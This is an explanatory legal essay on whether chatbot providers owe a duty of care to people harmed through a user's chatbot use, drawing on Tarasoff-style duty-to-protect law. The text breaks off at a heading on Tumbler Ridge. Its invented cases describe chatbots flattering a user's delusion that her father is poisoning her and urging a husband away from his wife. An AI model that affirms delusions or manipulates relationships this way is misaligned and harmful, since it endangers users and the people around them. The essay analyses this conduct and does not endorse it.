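# Should AI providers owe duties to people harmed by someone else's chatbot relationship?

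## Who is harmed, and what the law usually asks of outsiders

Third-party liability for chatbots concerns whether the companies that offer chatbots owe any legal duty to people who never used them. A third party here is anyone other than the user who is harmed through the user's dealings with a chatbot, such as a partner, a child or the target of an attack. The provider is the company that offers the chatbot to the public and can see, restrict or close accounts. ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that by September the company faced more than 50 lawsuits over harm to users or people around them. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss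 Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that the company has asked a US court to dismiss those that followed a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

Three invented cases make the question concrete.

In the violence case, a man whose girlfriend has left him spends three weeks telling a chatbot how he will kill her. The chatbot refuses to help and urges him to see a doctor. The provider's software flags the conversation, an employee reads it, and the provider closes the account without telling anyone. A month later he attacks her.

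In the delusion case, a woman who lives with her father comes to believe that he is poisoning her food. Night after night she tells a chatbot about it, and the chatbot agrees with her, praises her alertness and cites his shopping receipts as new proof. Because she never writes about hurting him, no filter flags the conversations and no employee reviews them before she stabs him one evening.

In the marriage case, a husband asks a chatbot how to handle quarrels with his wife. Six months later, he talks to it for four hours a day and calls it his girlfriend. It tells him that his wife is cold and that he deserves better, and he moves out. Nobody has done anything unlawful, but his wife and two children have lost his company and part of the household's income.

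The former girlfriend and the father have bodily injuries, which negligence law compensates most readily. The wife and children have grief and less money. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, treat losses like theirs as a separate category of harm because they fall on people whose relationships with the user have shrunk, and a count of harms to users would leave out these losses.

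The provider's knowledge also differs between the cases. In the violence case, an employee read the threats. In the delusion case, the conversations were stored on the provider's servers, but no one there had read them. An employee who read the husband's conversations would have found an unhappy man and nothing to report. The chatbot's contribution to the harm differs too. It gave the violent man no help, but it fed the daughter's false belief for weeks through sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users. So the former girlfriend's best argument is that the provider knew about the threats and did nothing, while the father's is that the provider's product helped cause the attack. These are different legal theories, and an argument for one does not establish the other.

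### What a negligence claim requires

All three cases would probably reach an American court at least partly as claims in negligence, the branch of civil law that makes people pay for injuries they cause by carelessness. The claimant has to establish a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care toward her), a breach of that duty, a causal link between the breach and the injury, and damage of a kind the law compensates. The former girlfriend would have to show that the provider was obliged to consider her safety, that a careful provider would have done more than close the account, and that doing more would have prevented the attack. Only her injuries would be undisputed. The wife in the marriage case would also struggle to prove causation, because her husband might have left her even without the chatbot.

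A judge first decides, as a question of law, whether the defendant owed a duty. Only then may a jury consider whether the defendant breached it, as the torts casebook chapter *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)* sets out. A provider that persuades the judge it owed no duty can therefore end the case before a jury hears what its staff read and why they did not call the police.

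### No duty to rescue, and the exceptions

California's law deserves the closest look because OpenAI and several of its rivals have their headquarters there, and because the state's supreme court restated the rules in 2021. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*, three young athletes sued two sports bodies for failing to protect them from a taekwondo coach who sexually abused them. Justice Kruger (2021) began with an 1872 statute that makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their own lack of ordinary care. But courts apply it to people who created the risk or made the victim's position worse. Someone who merely comes upon a drowning swimmer or a mugging has no duty to help. As a general rule, nobody has to control another person's conduct or warn the people it endangers.

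Kruger gives several reasons why this rather harsh rule has lasted. People should be free to choose whether to help a stranger. Courts would find it hard to say how much unselfishness the law demands. And when fifty people stand by, no workable rule identifies which of them should have acted. The first and third reasons apply less well to a chatbot provider, because there is little liberal case for protecting a corporation's freedom to ignore a stranger, and only one company holds the account. Setting a standard would still be difficult, and may be harder than in any of the older cases because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots.

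The rule has exceptions. A legislature can impose a duty by statute, and a person who starts to help must do so with reasonable care. The exception that matters most for chatbots is the special relationship, which creates a duty where the law would usually impose none. The defendant can have this relationship with the victim, who then has a right to expect protection, as a hotel guest does from an innkeeper, or with the dangerous person, if the defendant has some ability to control him, as an employer does an employee. California's courts put psychotherapists and their patients in the second group in the 1976 *Tarasoff* case, and people who want a similar duty for chatbots usually start from that case.

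In the taekwondo case, the intermediate court let the claim against USA Taekwondo proceed because that body could control the coach; it had registered him, disciplined him and finally banned him. The court dismissed the claim against the US Olympic Committee, which could regulate USA Taekwondo but had no such control over the coach. The supreme court approved the intermediate court's method but took no view on how it had been applied. A provider that can suspend a user looks more like USA Taekwondo than the Olympic Committee, but a suspension does less to protect potential victims. The ban kept the coach away from the competitions where he met his victims, whereas closing a violent man's chat account does not restrict his movements.

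A special relationship is also only the first step. The court then asks whether policy reasons justify limiting the duty, including how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, how blameworthy that conduct was, and what burden a duty would put on the defendant and the community. These factors can limit a duty but cannot create one. Kruger's example is a landlord whose tenant was hit in a gang shooting. Although the two had a special relationship, the court refused to make landlords turn away people they believed were gang members, because the screening would have led to arbitrary discrimination and prevented few shootings. A provider could make a similar argument against a duty to act on every user who sounds dangerous.

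Another precedent in the opinion, *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), is a problem for anyone who would treat a chatbot as a kind of counsellor. After their child's suicide, parents sued church counsellors who were not therapists. The court found no custody or control, and so no duty to protect. A chatbot also talks with people in distress without a therapist's licence.

### Harmful acts and failures to protect

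A claimant does not need to show a special relationship if the defendant helped to cause the injury. Lawyers traditionally distinguished misfeasance, or doing harm, from nonfeasance, or merely letting it happen. Kruger calls those words imprecise because almost any carelessness can pass for an omission. A driver who does not brake, for example, has "failed to act". The better test is whether the defendant's "entire conduct created a risk of harm". If it did, the ordinary duty of care applies.

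A defendant can still owe a duty of care when a criminal directly causes the injury. Kruger discusses an earlier case in which a company left a truck unsecured in a high-crime area, and someone stole it and injured a person with it. The claim still concerned the company's own conduct, because leaving the truck there had raised the risk.

The father in the delusion case would argue along these lines that, although his daughter held the knife, the provider had released a product that agreed with her every night. The violence case, as told above, involves a failure to protect. If the chatbot had also worked out for the man when his former girlfriend walks home alone, the case would be at least partly about a harmful act. Real conversations will often involve both, and a provider will answer that the chatbot merely gave back what the user put in. Justice Cuéllar conceded in a concurring opinion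 that the line between a bystander and someone who creates a risk can be subtle in principle and hard to apply.

The marriage case is hard to place on either side of this distinction. Even if the chatbot persuaded the husband to leave, the ordinary duty of people whose conduct creates risks is to avoid causing *physical* harm. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, uses that wording in a passage reproduced in the casebook chapter *Negligence*. A duty covering loneliness and lost income would have to come from some further rule.

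### Whose injury is it?

The father has a direct claim because he was injured himself. A derivative claim depends on an injury to the user. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleges that he had become deeply attached to a persona on the chatbot service Character.AI and experienced it as a romantic partner. Great as her own loss is, the central question in such a case is what the company owed her son, who was its user. The parents in *Nally* were in the same position. Suits like these can succeed without any court deciding that providers owe something to outsiders, so a bereaved parent's win is weak evidence about how the stabbed father's claim would fare.

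When a user kills someone, the victim's family, like a dead user's parents, sues over another person's death. But the victim was a third party, so the family's claim depends on whether the provider owed a duty to outsiders. The wife in the marriage case cannot base a claim on an injury to her husband. The law does not treat a man who leaves by choice as injured, so she would have to sue for her own injury.

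### What a provider can see and do

Whether a provider has "control" over a user depends partly on engineering and partly on which company is involved. Nguyen and colleagues define AI companions as systems built for sustained social and emotional interaction, and they studied Replika and Character.AI. Users also steer general assistants such as ChatGPT into the same role. Nguyen and colleagues cite recent US surveys in which 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. The term "companion chatbot" is most useful when it covers both apps designed for intimacy and assistants that people use that way. A duty that covered only apps sold as companions would not apply to the case of the husband who began by asking an assistant about quarrels.

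A companion app may also run on a model rented from another company. The app's operator then holds the account, and the model's maker may keep little or no data. Some of OpenAI's business customers have "zero data retention", but OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw that arrangement for particular models after written notice. It may also store and review flagged content where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

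OpenAI keeps consumer ChatGPT chats in a user's account until the user deletes them, then erases them within 30 days, with some legal and technical exceptions, according to its *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*. It may keep even a "temporary" chat for 30 days for safety purposes, according to its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*. The daughter's weeks of conversation would therefore normally still exist. Outsiders know that such records are kept. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of conversations in the first half of 2026.

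According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company scans what users write with tools that include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models and blocklists, and trained staff then read flagged conversations in context. Danger can build up slowly across many chats, so the company has added "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next for a limited time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, safe responses across several conversations improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. The announcement gives no starting rate, so the figure is little help in estimating how many dangerous conversations still get an ordinary answer.

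Software can also partly detect the slower, less obvious patterns in the delusion and marriage cases. Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 conversations donated by adult users of Replika and Character.AI, and found that openly available models could satisfactorily detect 12 of 14 behaviours linked to emotional overreliance. At least one such behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but visible relational harm appeared in only 10.5%. A system that flagged every sign of dependence would therefore mostly flag people whose conversations showed no harm.

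The provider can change what the chatbot says without notifying anyone. Retraining with the help of mental health experts cut unsatisfactory replies to users in distress by 65 to 80%, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). This measure probably matters most for the father in the delusion case, but OpenAI had acknowledged earlier that year that its safeguards can degrade in long conversations, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* noted.

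A provider can also restrict the user. ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). But a ban may not keep someone out. Dupré recounts that months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI debated whether to alert the police about the future attacker, decided against it and closed her account, and that she then opened another.

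Finally, the provider can contact someone. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, from August 2025, said that the company "may" refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to law enforcement. By April 2026, OpenAI said that it does notify the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user has not spelled out target, means and timing. It made over 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that this number came with no baseline.

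One referral closely resembles the violence case. OpenAI told the FBI about a Florida man who had described to ChatGPT how he would rape and kill his former girlfriend. Police checked that she was safe and arrested him in May 2026, and he pleaded guilty to three felonies in August, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, citing *USA Today* (*佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了*, 2026). The file that reached the local police contained his messages but none of the chatbot's replies, so it was enough to judge how dangerous he was but not what the chatbot had contributed.

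OpenAI's other channels reach people close to the user. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get an alert about acute distress. Adults can nominate a friend or relative to receive a short notice, without any transcript, after a human review. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) limits these notices to signs of self-harm. The company's April statement allows for contacting "others who are best positioned to help", but describes no procedure for warning the person a user has threatened. In Florida it was the police who went to the woman's home to check on her. She had feared the man's reaction when she broke up with him, and had saved screenshots of the harassing and threatening messages he sent her afterwards.

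## What clinicians owe to people who are not their patients

In August 1969 a psychologist in Berkeley reported a dangerous patient to the police, much as OpenAI later reported the man in Florida. Nobody warned the woman he wanted to kill, or her parents, and two months later he killed her. Her parents sued, which led to the California Supreme Court's decision in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). Courts and legislatures across the United States have since adopted, narrowed or rejected that decision.

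### The Tarasoff decision

The patient, Prosenjit Poddar, was in outpatient therapy at a University of California hospital. According to the parents' complaint, he told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a girl when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but Moore could readily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, incorrectly says that Poddar's doctors had the victim's name, and gives this as one reason the case differs from chatbot conversations.

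Moore decided that Poddar should go to a mental hospital for observation, and asked the campus police for help. Officers detained Poddar, thought him rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from Tatiana. Moore's superior then asked the police to return Moore's letter, ordered staff to destroy the copies and the therapy notes, and stopped any further attempt to confine Poddar. Poddar talked Tatiana's brother into sharing an apartment near her home, and killed her shortly after she returned.

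In 1974 the court held that therapists had a duty to warn. It reheard the case and in 1976 replaced that duty with a duty to protect. Under the 1976 rule, a therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the circumstances, that may mean warning the victim, warning someone likely to tell the victim, calling the police or taking some other step. *Volk v. DeMeerleer Study* (Kuszler and Price, 2018), a survey of American law for the Washington legislature, attributes a good deal of later confusion to the change of wording. It finds that the two duties now require much the same things in most states.

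People still tend to remember *Tarasoff* as a case about warnings, partly because the therapists were public employees. California law gave them immunity for failing to have Poddar confined, so the parents could sue only over the failure to warn. The court ruled that the parents could amend their complaint and continue the suit, but it did not find anyone negligent. Justice Mosk agreed with that result but doubted that the therapists should have had to do more than tell the police.

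Justice Tobriner, for the majority, held that the therapists' special relationship with Poddar was enough to create a duty to Tatiana, although they had no relationship with her. He relied on older cases in which courts had held doctors liable to people who caught a disease from a patient, when the doctor had missed the diagnosis or failed to tell the family. He left open whether foreseeable danger could ever create a duty without a special relationship.

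The court held that the police had no special relationship with Poddar or Tatiana, and so no duty to warn her. The therapists owed her reasonable care, even though they could only ask for Poddar's detention and the police were the only people who had physically held him. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the duty comes from the power to control someone.

The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies told the court that therapists cannot predict violence and that their forecasts are wrong more often than right. Tobriner replied that the law requires only ordinary professional skill, and that a therapist who uses it but is mistaken is not liable. In this case, the therapists had predicted the killing correctly. He also thought that a mistaken warning does far less damage than mistaken confinement, and he was willing to accept some unnecessary warnings to save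 lives.

On confidentiality, he wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," and pointed to a 1965 statute that already lifted the courtroom privilege for a patient's words when disclosure was necessary to prevent danger. He also wrote that therapists should not routinely report threats, since patients carry out very few of them, and that any necessary disclosure should be discreet and reveal as little as possible.

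### What the dissenters feared

Mosk objected to the words "should have determined". He argued that if psychiatrists cannot reliably predict violence, a jury has no professional standard for judging a psychiatrist who failed to predict it. He would have limited the duty to therapists who actually foresaw the violence.

Justice Clark would have imposed no duty. He thought the legislature had already settled the question in favour of confidentiality when it rewrote the state's mental health law. Even without that statute, he expected the majority's rule to increase violence. Some people would avoid treatment if they knew a therapist might report them. Others would come but hold back the thoughts that most needed attention, and patients who were reported would lose the trust on which treatment depends. Since many patients voice threats and few act on them, most of the people whose treatment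 suffered would never have hurt anyone. Therapists worried about lawsuits would also protect themselves by having more patients committed.

As evidence, Clark cited 989 people whom psychiatrists had judged too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital. After a court ruling forced their transfer to ordinary hospitals, only seven behaved dangerously enough in the following year to be sent back. This is striking evidence against the psychiatrists' judgment, but slightly weaker than it looks, because most of the group were still in hospital, where staff could watch them and they had fewer chances to hurt anyone.

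Tobriner and Clark disagreed partly about how much harm a warning does. Tobriner considered the harm to the one patient whom a therapist reports, while Clark considered the effect on everyone who hears that therapists report people. That group is much larger for a service with hundreds of millions of users. But Clark assumed that the conversations he wanted to protect were treatment and made patients less dangerous.

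### How California narrowed the duty

Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court considered a threat against no particular person. A county had sent a juvenile offender home on temporary leave although it knew he was violent towards young children. He had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, without saying which one, and within 24 hours he murdered a neighbour's child. As Kuszler and Price recount, the court held that the county had no duty to warn anyone, because the victim belonged to "a large amorphous public group of potential targets". The court also feared that alerting the public to every such release would produce a "cacophony of warnings" that would protect hardly anyone.

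*Thompson* would make it harder for many victims of mass violence to show that they were owed a duty. If a user tells a chatbot that he wants to shoot strangers, his potential victims are no more identifiable than the neighbourhood child in that case. If he names a school, its pupils may be identifiable enough, but *Thompson* does not settle that.

In 1985 California's legislature narrowed the rule again with section 43.92 of the Civil Code. A psychotherapist is now liable for failing to predict or prevent a patient's violence only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. This is narrower than Mosk had wanted, since a therapist who foresees an attack is not liable under the section unless the patient has communicated a threat. A therapist who makes reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police has met the duty.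 In 2013 the legislature removed the word "warn" and kept "protect", and said it intended no substantive change.

Suppose the man in the violence case had confided in a Californian therapist instead of a chatbot. The threat was serious and the victim obvious, so a therapist who just stopped seeing him, as the provider just closed his account, would have been in legal trouble. In the delusion case, the daughter never spoke of hurting her father, so even a therapist who had listened to her every night would owe him nothing under the statute, however alarming her beliefs were.

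A clinician's duty to protect other people can arise from a threat reported by a patient's relative. In *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004), a former police officer, distraught that his ex-girlfriend was seeing another man, told his father that he was thinking of killing the man. The father told his son's therapist, who helped get the son admitted to hospital as a voluntary patient. The hospital discharged him the next day, and a day later he killed the new boyfriend and himself. A Californian appeal court held that a message from a close relative can count as the patient's own communication if the relative passes it on to help the treatment. By analogy, a provider that owed a clinician's duty might have to take seriously an email from a user's worried father. The analogy is loose, because the father in *Ewing* was helping with treatment by a therapist who already knew his son.

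### Washington's wider rule

Washington reached the opposite conclusion in 2016. Jan DeMeerleer had been seeing the psychiatrist Howard Ashby as an outpatient for nine years. DeMeerleer had reported suicidal and homicidal thoughts, had fantasised about revenge after his divorce, and had once waited with two loaded guns for the people who had vandalised his truck. But he had never mentioned wanting to hurt Rebecca Schiering, his fiancée, or her children. At his last appointment, in April 2010, he mentioned suicidal thoughts. Ashby continued his medication and wrote in his notes that it was not a real clinical problem but they would keep an eye on it. In July Schiering ended the relationship. Within two days DeMeerleer killed her and her nine-year-old son, tried to kill another son, and then killed himself.

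In *Volk v. DeMeerleer*, the Washington Supreme Court's majority held that Ashby owed a duty to all foreseeable victims of his patient, DeMeerleer, whether or not DeMeerleer had threatened or named them. A jury would decide whether Schiering and her sons were foreseeable. An affidavit from a forensic psychiatrist allowed the claim to proceed. He believed that Ashby should have scheduled follow-up appointments and questioned DeMeerleer more closely about suicide, because suicidal patients often disclose homicidal thoughts when asked. Reasonable care in Washington can therefore include asking better questions and providing better treatment, well before there is anyone to warn.

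The judges disagreed about how much control a therapist must have over a patient to owe a duty to others. Ashby argued that he could not control a patient who visited his office occasionally. The majority answered that the duty rests on a "definite, established, and continuing" relationship, which gives a professional unusual insight into how dangerous a patient is and who might get hurt. It said a therapist needs only some means of influencing the patient, such as closer monitoring or involving the family. Justice Wiggins, in dissent, could not see how a person can have a duty to control someone he has no ability to control. He wrote that on the majority's reasoning, the duty could extend to teammates, partners and anyone else with lasting influence over another person.

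Wiggins meant that as a criticism, but a lawyer suing a chatbot provider could quote it with approval. The lawyer would still have difficulty, because the majority tied the duty to the standards of the mental health profession. Ashby's conduct could go before a jury because another psychiatrist could describe what a competent psychiatrist does, and chatbot providers have no comparable body of practice.

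In Psychiatric News' *Court Expands Tarasoff Duties in Washington State* (2017), the president of the American Psychiatric Association criticised the ruling, calling it an unreasonable burden to hold professionals liable to people whom a patient had never threatened. The head of the state's psychiatric association predicted more involuntary commitments and fewer clinicians willing to treat potentially violent patients. Clark had made largely the same predictions in 1976. The Washington majority had already answered them by citing a 1984 study of *Tarasoff*'s effects, which found that therapists had neither stopped treating dangerous patients nor committed more of them. But that study provided little evidence about people who had never sought treatment.

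Physicians Insurance's *Guidance on New Duty to Warn or Protect Standards* (2017), issued with the state's hospital and medical associations, told clinicians to assess and document the risk of violence, to notify the police before contacting potential victims, and to consider relatives, colleagues and others in the patient's social circle. It could offer no firm guidance on who counts as a foreseeable victim, because juries would decide that afterwards.

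Kuszler and Price asked Washington's mental health providers what they had done about the ruling. About half of those surveyed had already changed their practice, and 70% were considering changes. Some now screened out high-risk patients, questioned patients more closely about violent intentions or called the police more often. A few planned to retire or cut back severely. Malpractice insurers reported no increase in claims and had not raised premiums. The survey took place within a year of the decision and relied on self-reports, so it is better evidence of worry than of lasting change. Clark had expected providers to screen out risky patients, which could leave the most dangerous people without a therapist.

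### Fifty states, several counts

Counts of the states with a mandatory duty differ. Lior gives 29 states that require clinicians to act, 17 that only allow them to disclose a threat, and four with no rule. Kuszler and Price, who included the District of Columbia, found 34 mandatory, nine permissive and eight with no rule in 2017. Johnson, Persad and Sisti (2014), in *The Tarasoff Rule*, also list 34 mandatory states, but their list includes some different ones, such as Iowa, where Kuszler and Price found that the supreme court had expressly declined to adopt the duty. Johnson and colleagues explain that some surveys include states whose courts have only said they would impose a duty on the right facts, while others leave those states out.

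Recent legislation has also made these figures out of date. The malpractice insurer Coverys lists Maine, North Carolina, North Dakota and Nevada as the four states without a duty. But Nevada enacted a mandatory duty in 2015, which Kuszler and Price also missed, and Maine followed in 2019 with a duty to warn and protect, under *An Act To Impose on Mental Health Professionals a Duty To Warn*. Counting both states as mandatory in Kuszler and Price's tally gives 36 jurisdictions with a mandatory duty, nine with a permissive rule and six with neither. That is probably the best current estimate, if no other state has changed its law since 2017.

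The wording also varies by state. Nevada's *NRS 629.550* (2022) has one of the stricter triggers: the patient must communicate an explicit threat of imminent serious physical harm or death to an identifiable person, and the professional must judge that he has the intent and ability to carry it out. The professional then chooses between placing him on a mental health crisis hold, asking a court to order one, and making a reasonable effort to notify the victim, the police force nearest the victim's home and, if the victim is a child, a parent. Maine requires only a reasonable belief, based on communications with the patient, that he is likely to commit violence that seriously endangers himself or others.

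Johnson and colleagues found that readings of "imminent" ranged from a few days to several months. A test of intent at least helps one group of patients. PLUS's *Tarasoff, Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder, and the Duty to Warn* (2026) describes people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who cannot stop imagining that they will stab a partner. The thought horrifies them, and they are no more likely than anyone else to act on it, but an untrained listener can easily mistake it for a threat.

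Permissive rules do not fully protect clinicians. Johnson and colleagues point out that such a statute shields a therapist who discloses, but not necessarily one who stays silent before a patient hurts someone. In a state with no rule, the patient may sue over a disclosure and the victim over silence. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* (Soulier, Maislen and Beck, 2010) mentions a psychiatrist who lost a confidentiality case after giving a *Tarasoff* warning. New York has tried to protect clinicians from both kinds of lawsuit. Its legislature made reporting mandatory in 2013, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures, but clinicians are not liable for either choice if they decide reasonably and in good faith.

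The Texas Supreme Court refused to create a duty in *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999). A psychiatrist was treating a man who had delusional beliefs about his stepfather. Her notes recorded that he felt like killing the stepfather but had decided not to. He was discharged after a week in hospital and shot the stepfather dead within a month. The court rejected the widow's claim because the state's confidentiality statute allowed professionals to tell medical staff or the police about a danger, but not the person at risk. A duty to warn would therefore have required them to break the statute. The facts are close to the delusion case, and the psychiatrist had a clearer signal than the provider did because her patient had mentioned killing.

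That reasoning has limits outside medicine because the Texas court was interpreting a statute about mental health records. A chatbot provider would need another law that prevented it from warning people. Courts elsewhere are still refusing to extend the duty even where no law conflicts with it. PLUS reports that in January 2025 a Connecticut judge declined to hold a psychiatric facility responsible to a victim on facts much like Tarasoff's.

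A clinician who has no duty to warn can still take on a narrower duty by getting involved. A Utah therapist called the police to help move a suicidal patient to a secure unit. She knew that he sometimes kept a gun in his truck and had just been out to it, but when the dispatcher asked, she said he had no weapon. In the struggle, a gun in his pocket went off and shot an officer in the foot. The patient had never threatened the officer, so Utah's statute gave the therapist no duty to protect him. But according to *Application of the Common Law Duty of Care*, the state's supreme court held in 2008 that she had to use reasonable care in answering the dispatcher's question. The same principle could apply to a provider that refers a user to the police and gets an important fact wrong.

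### Professional codes and licences

Clinicians are also bound by professional ethics codes, most of which permit disclosure rather than require it. The American Psychological Association's code lets psychologists disclose information without consent, where the law permits it, to protect others from harm. NCSL notes that the association has argued for leaving such decisions to professional judgment. Under the American Counseling Association's code, confidentiality does not apply when disclosure is required to protect clients or "identified others" from serious and foreseeable harm. Social workers have a similar exception for harm that is serious, foreseeable and imminent, and should disclose only what is necessary. The psychiatrists' code, which the Washington Supreme Court cited to support its ruling, allows disclosure when the treating psychiatrist judges the danger to be significant.

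The UK's General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, goes a little further. Doctors may disclose patient information without consent when silence could expose others to death or serious harm, though they should normally ask the patient first if that is safe and practicable. If the patient refuses and the danger to others outweighs the patient's interest in privacy, the doctor should promptly inform an appropriate person or authority. This guidance expects more of doctors than is expected of ordinary citizens, since the UK has no general legal duty to report crimes, as *Disclosure of non-recent (historic) childhood sexual abuse* points out.

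Asking the patient first may also protect the therapeutic relationship. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which therapists who discussed a warning with the patient beforehand said that it had helped the relationship or made no difference, while warnings without prior discussion damaged it. No provider has described asking a user about a police referral in advance, and doing so might be a bad idea when the user is a violent stranger online.

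These exceptions cover danger, so they do not allow a therapist to telephone a wife because her husband is drifting away from her. Family therapists come closest to treating relatives as people with interests of their own, because they often see several members of a family together. The American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy commits its members to the welfare of families as well as individuals, but in practice its code mainly protects the people in treatment from one another. A therapist who sees a couple may not tell one partner the other's secrets without written permission, and she must make clear that decisions about separation, divorce and custody belong to the clients. A relative who never attends has no comparable protection under the code, although some families have sued therapists for harming them through a patient's treatment.

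A therapist in the marriage case would probably owe the wife nothing if only the husband were a client. But a therapist who let him call her his girlfriend, and who told him that his wife was cold and that he deserved better, would be risking her licence. The rules against romantic relationships with clients and against deciding for a client whether to stay married are meant mainly to protect clients, but they would have helped the husband's family too.

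Licensing gives these standards their force. A professional association can expel a member, but he can still practise. A state licensing board can reprimand him, order supervision, or suspend or revoke his licence, and many boards write professional codes into their own regulations. In Britain, the General Medical Council can bring a doctor before a tribunal that can suspend him or strike him off. A victim or relative can usually complain without having been a patient and without proving that the clinician owed her a duty of care, but she gets no compensation even if the complaint succeeds. Clinicians take the threat of discipline seriously enough that Nevada's statute protects them from it, as well as from lawsuits, if they use reasonable care in deciding whether they have a duty to act.

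### Canada and England

Canada's best-known rule on the subject comes from *Smith v. Jones* (1999). A defence lawyer sent a client charged with sexual assault to a psychiatrist for an assessment, and the man described in detail his plan to kidnap, rape and kill prostitutes in a particular part of Vancouver. The psychiatrist told the lawyer that the client was dangerous. When he later learned that the sentencing judge would not be told, he went to court for permission to disclose what he knew. Lawyer-client privilege covered the conversation, and Canadian law protects that privilege more strongly than almost any other confidence, but the Supreme Court of Canada allowed disclosure.

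The majority asked whether there was a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the risk was of serious bodily harm or death, and whether the danger was imminent. A fairly large group can be identifiable if the threat is specific enough, so the women working in one district of Vancouver qualified, although the children of one Californian neighbourhood had not. The majority added that serious psychological harm may count as serious bodily harm. The danger must create a sense of urgency to be imminent, but it needs no fixed deadline. Any disclosure should contain only what is necessary to prevent the harm.

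In *Smith v. Jones*, which is often cited alongside *Tarasoff*, the court decided when a professional *may* break a confidence. It did not hold that the psychiatrist would have owed damages if he had kept quiet. A similar rule would protect a provider if a user complained about being referred to the police, but it would not by itself give the former girlfriend in the violence case grounds to sue.

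English courts have been reluctant to hold clinicians liable for a patient's violence. In *Palmer v Tees Health Authority* (1999), the Court of Appeal rejected a claim by the mother of a small child whom a former psychiatric patient had murdered, largely because nobody could have identified the child as a victim beforehand. The more interesting case, *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2020), concerned the disclosure of a diagnosis. Doctors found that a man held in a secure hospital after killing his wife had Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness. His pregnant daughter had an even chance of carrying the gene, but he refused to let the doctors tell her. She learned of his diagnosis by accident after the birth, and later tested positive. She sued, saying she would have ended the pregnancy if she had known.

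Mrs Justice Yip held that the trust that had provided family therapy to father and daughter owed the daughter a limited duty of care. Its clinicians had to weigh her interest in knowing about a serious risk against her father's confidentiality and the public interest in keeping medical confidences. The daughter lost because responsible doctors could have made the same decision not to tell her, and because she had not proved that she would have had an abortion if told.

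This is the only one of these rules that requires a clinician to think about a relative without telling the clinician what to do next. A provider could satisfy a similar duty by seriously considering the wife or the father, recording its reasons and then doing nothing. Such a duty would be less demanding than *Volk*'s and less frightening for users. It would also be easy to satisfy on paper, and the daughter's defeat suggests that few relatives would win. The case may have limited relevance to providers, because the clinicians knew the daughter from therapy she had attended with her father, while a provider will usually know a user's relatives only from what the user has typed.

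| Rule | Trigger | Protected person | Required act |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Supreme Court, *Tarasoff* (1976) | Therapist determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence | The foreseeable victim | Reasonable care, which may include warning the victim or calling the police |
| California, *Thompson* (1980) | A threat against the public or an unidentified member of it | Nobody | None |
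| California, Civil Code 43.92 and *Ewing* (2004) | Patient communicates a serious threat of physical violence, directly or through a close relative | A reasonably identifiable victim | Protection; reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police are enough |
| Washington Supreme Court, *Volk* (2016) | Professional determines, or should determine, that a patient is dangerous; no threat needed | Any foreseeable victim | Reasonable care, which may include closer questioning, treatment, warning or commitment |
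| Nevada Revised Statutes | Explicit threat of imminent death or serious harm, with intent and ability | An identifiable person | A crisis hold, a court petition, or notice to the victim and police |
| Texas, *Thapar* (1999) | Danger of physical injury | Nobody has a claim for failure to warn | None; the professional may tell medical staff or the police |
| American professional codes | Harm to others, usually serious and foreseeable | Others; for counsellors, "identified others" | Usually none; disclosure is allowed and should be limited |
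| General Medical Council guidance (UK) | Risk of death or serious harm | Anyone at risk | Weigh the risk against privacy; disclose promptly if the risk is greater |
| Canada, *Smith v. Jones* (1999) | Clear, serious and imminent danger | An identifiable person or group | None; limited disclosure is allowed |
| England, *ABC* (2020) | Serious, foreseeable risk to a relative closely connected to the clinicians | That relative | Weigh the relative's interest against confidentiality |

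## The case for a clinician-style duty to protect

Supporters believe that when a provider learns a user is dangerous, it should have to take reasonable steps to protect the people the user might hurt, as most American states require of therapists. Their main example is the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because OpenAI had reviewed the attacker's conversations eight months earlier.

### What happened at Tumbler Ridge

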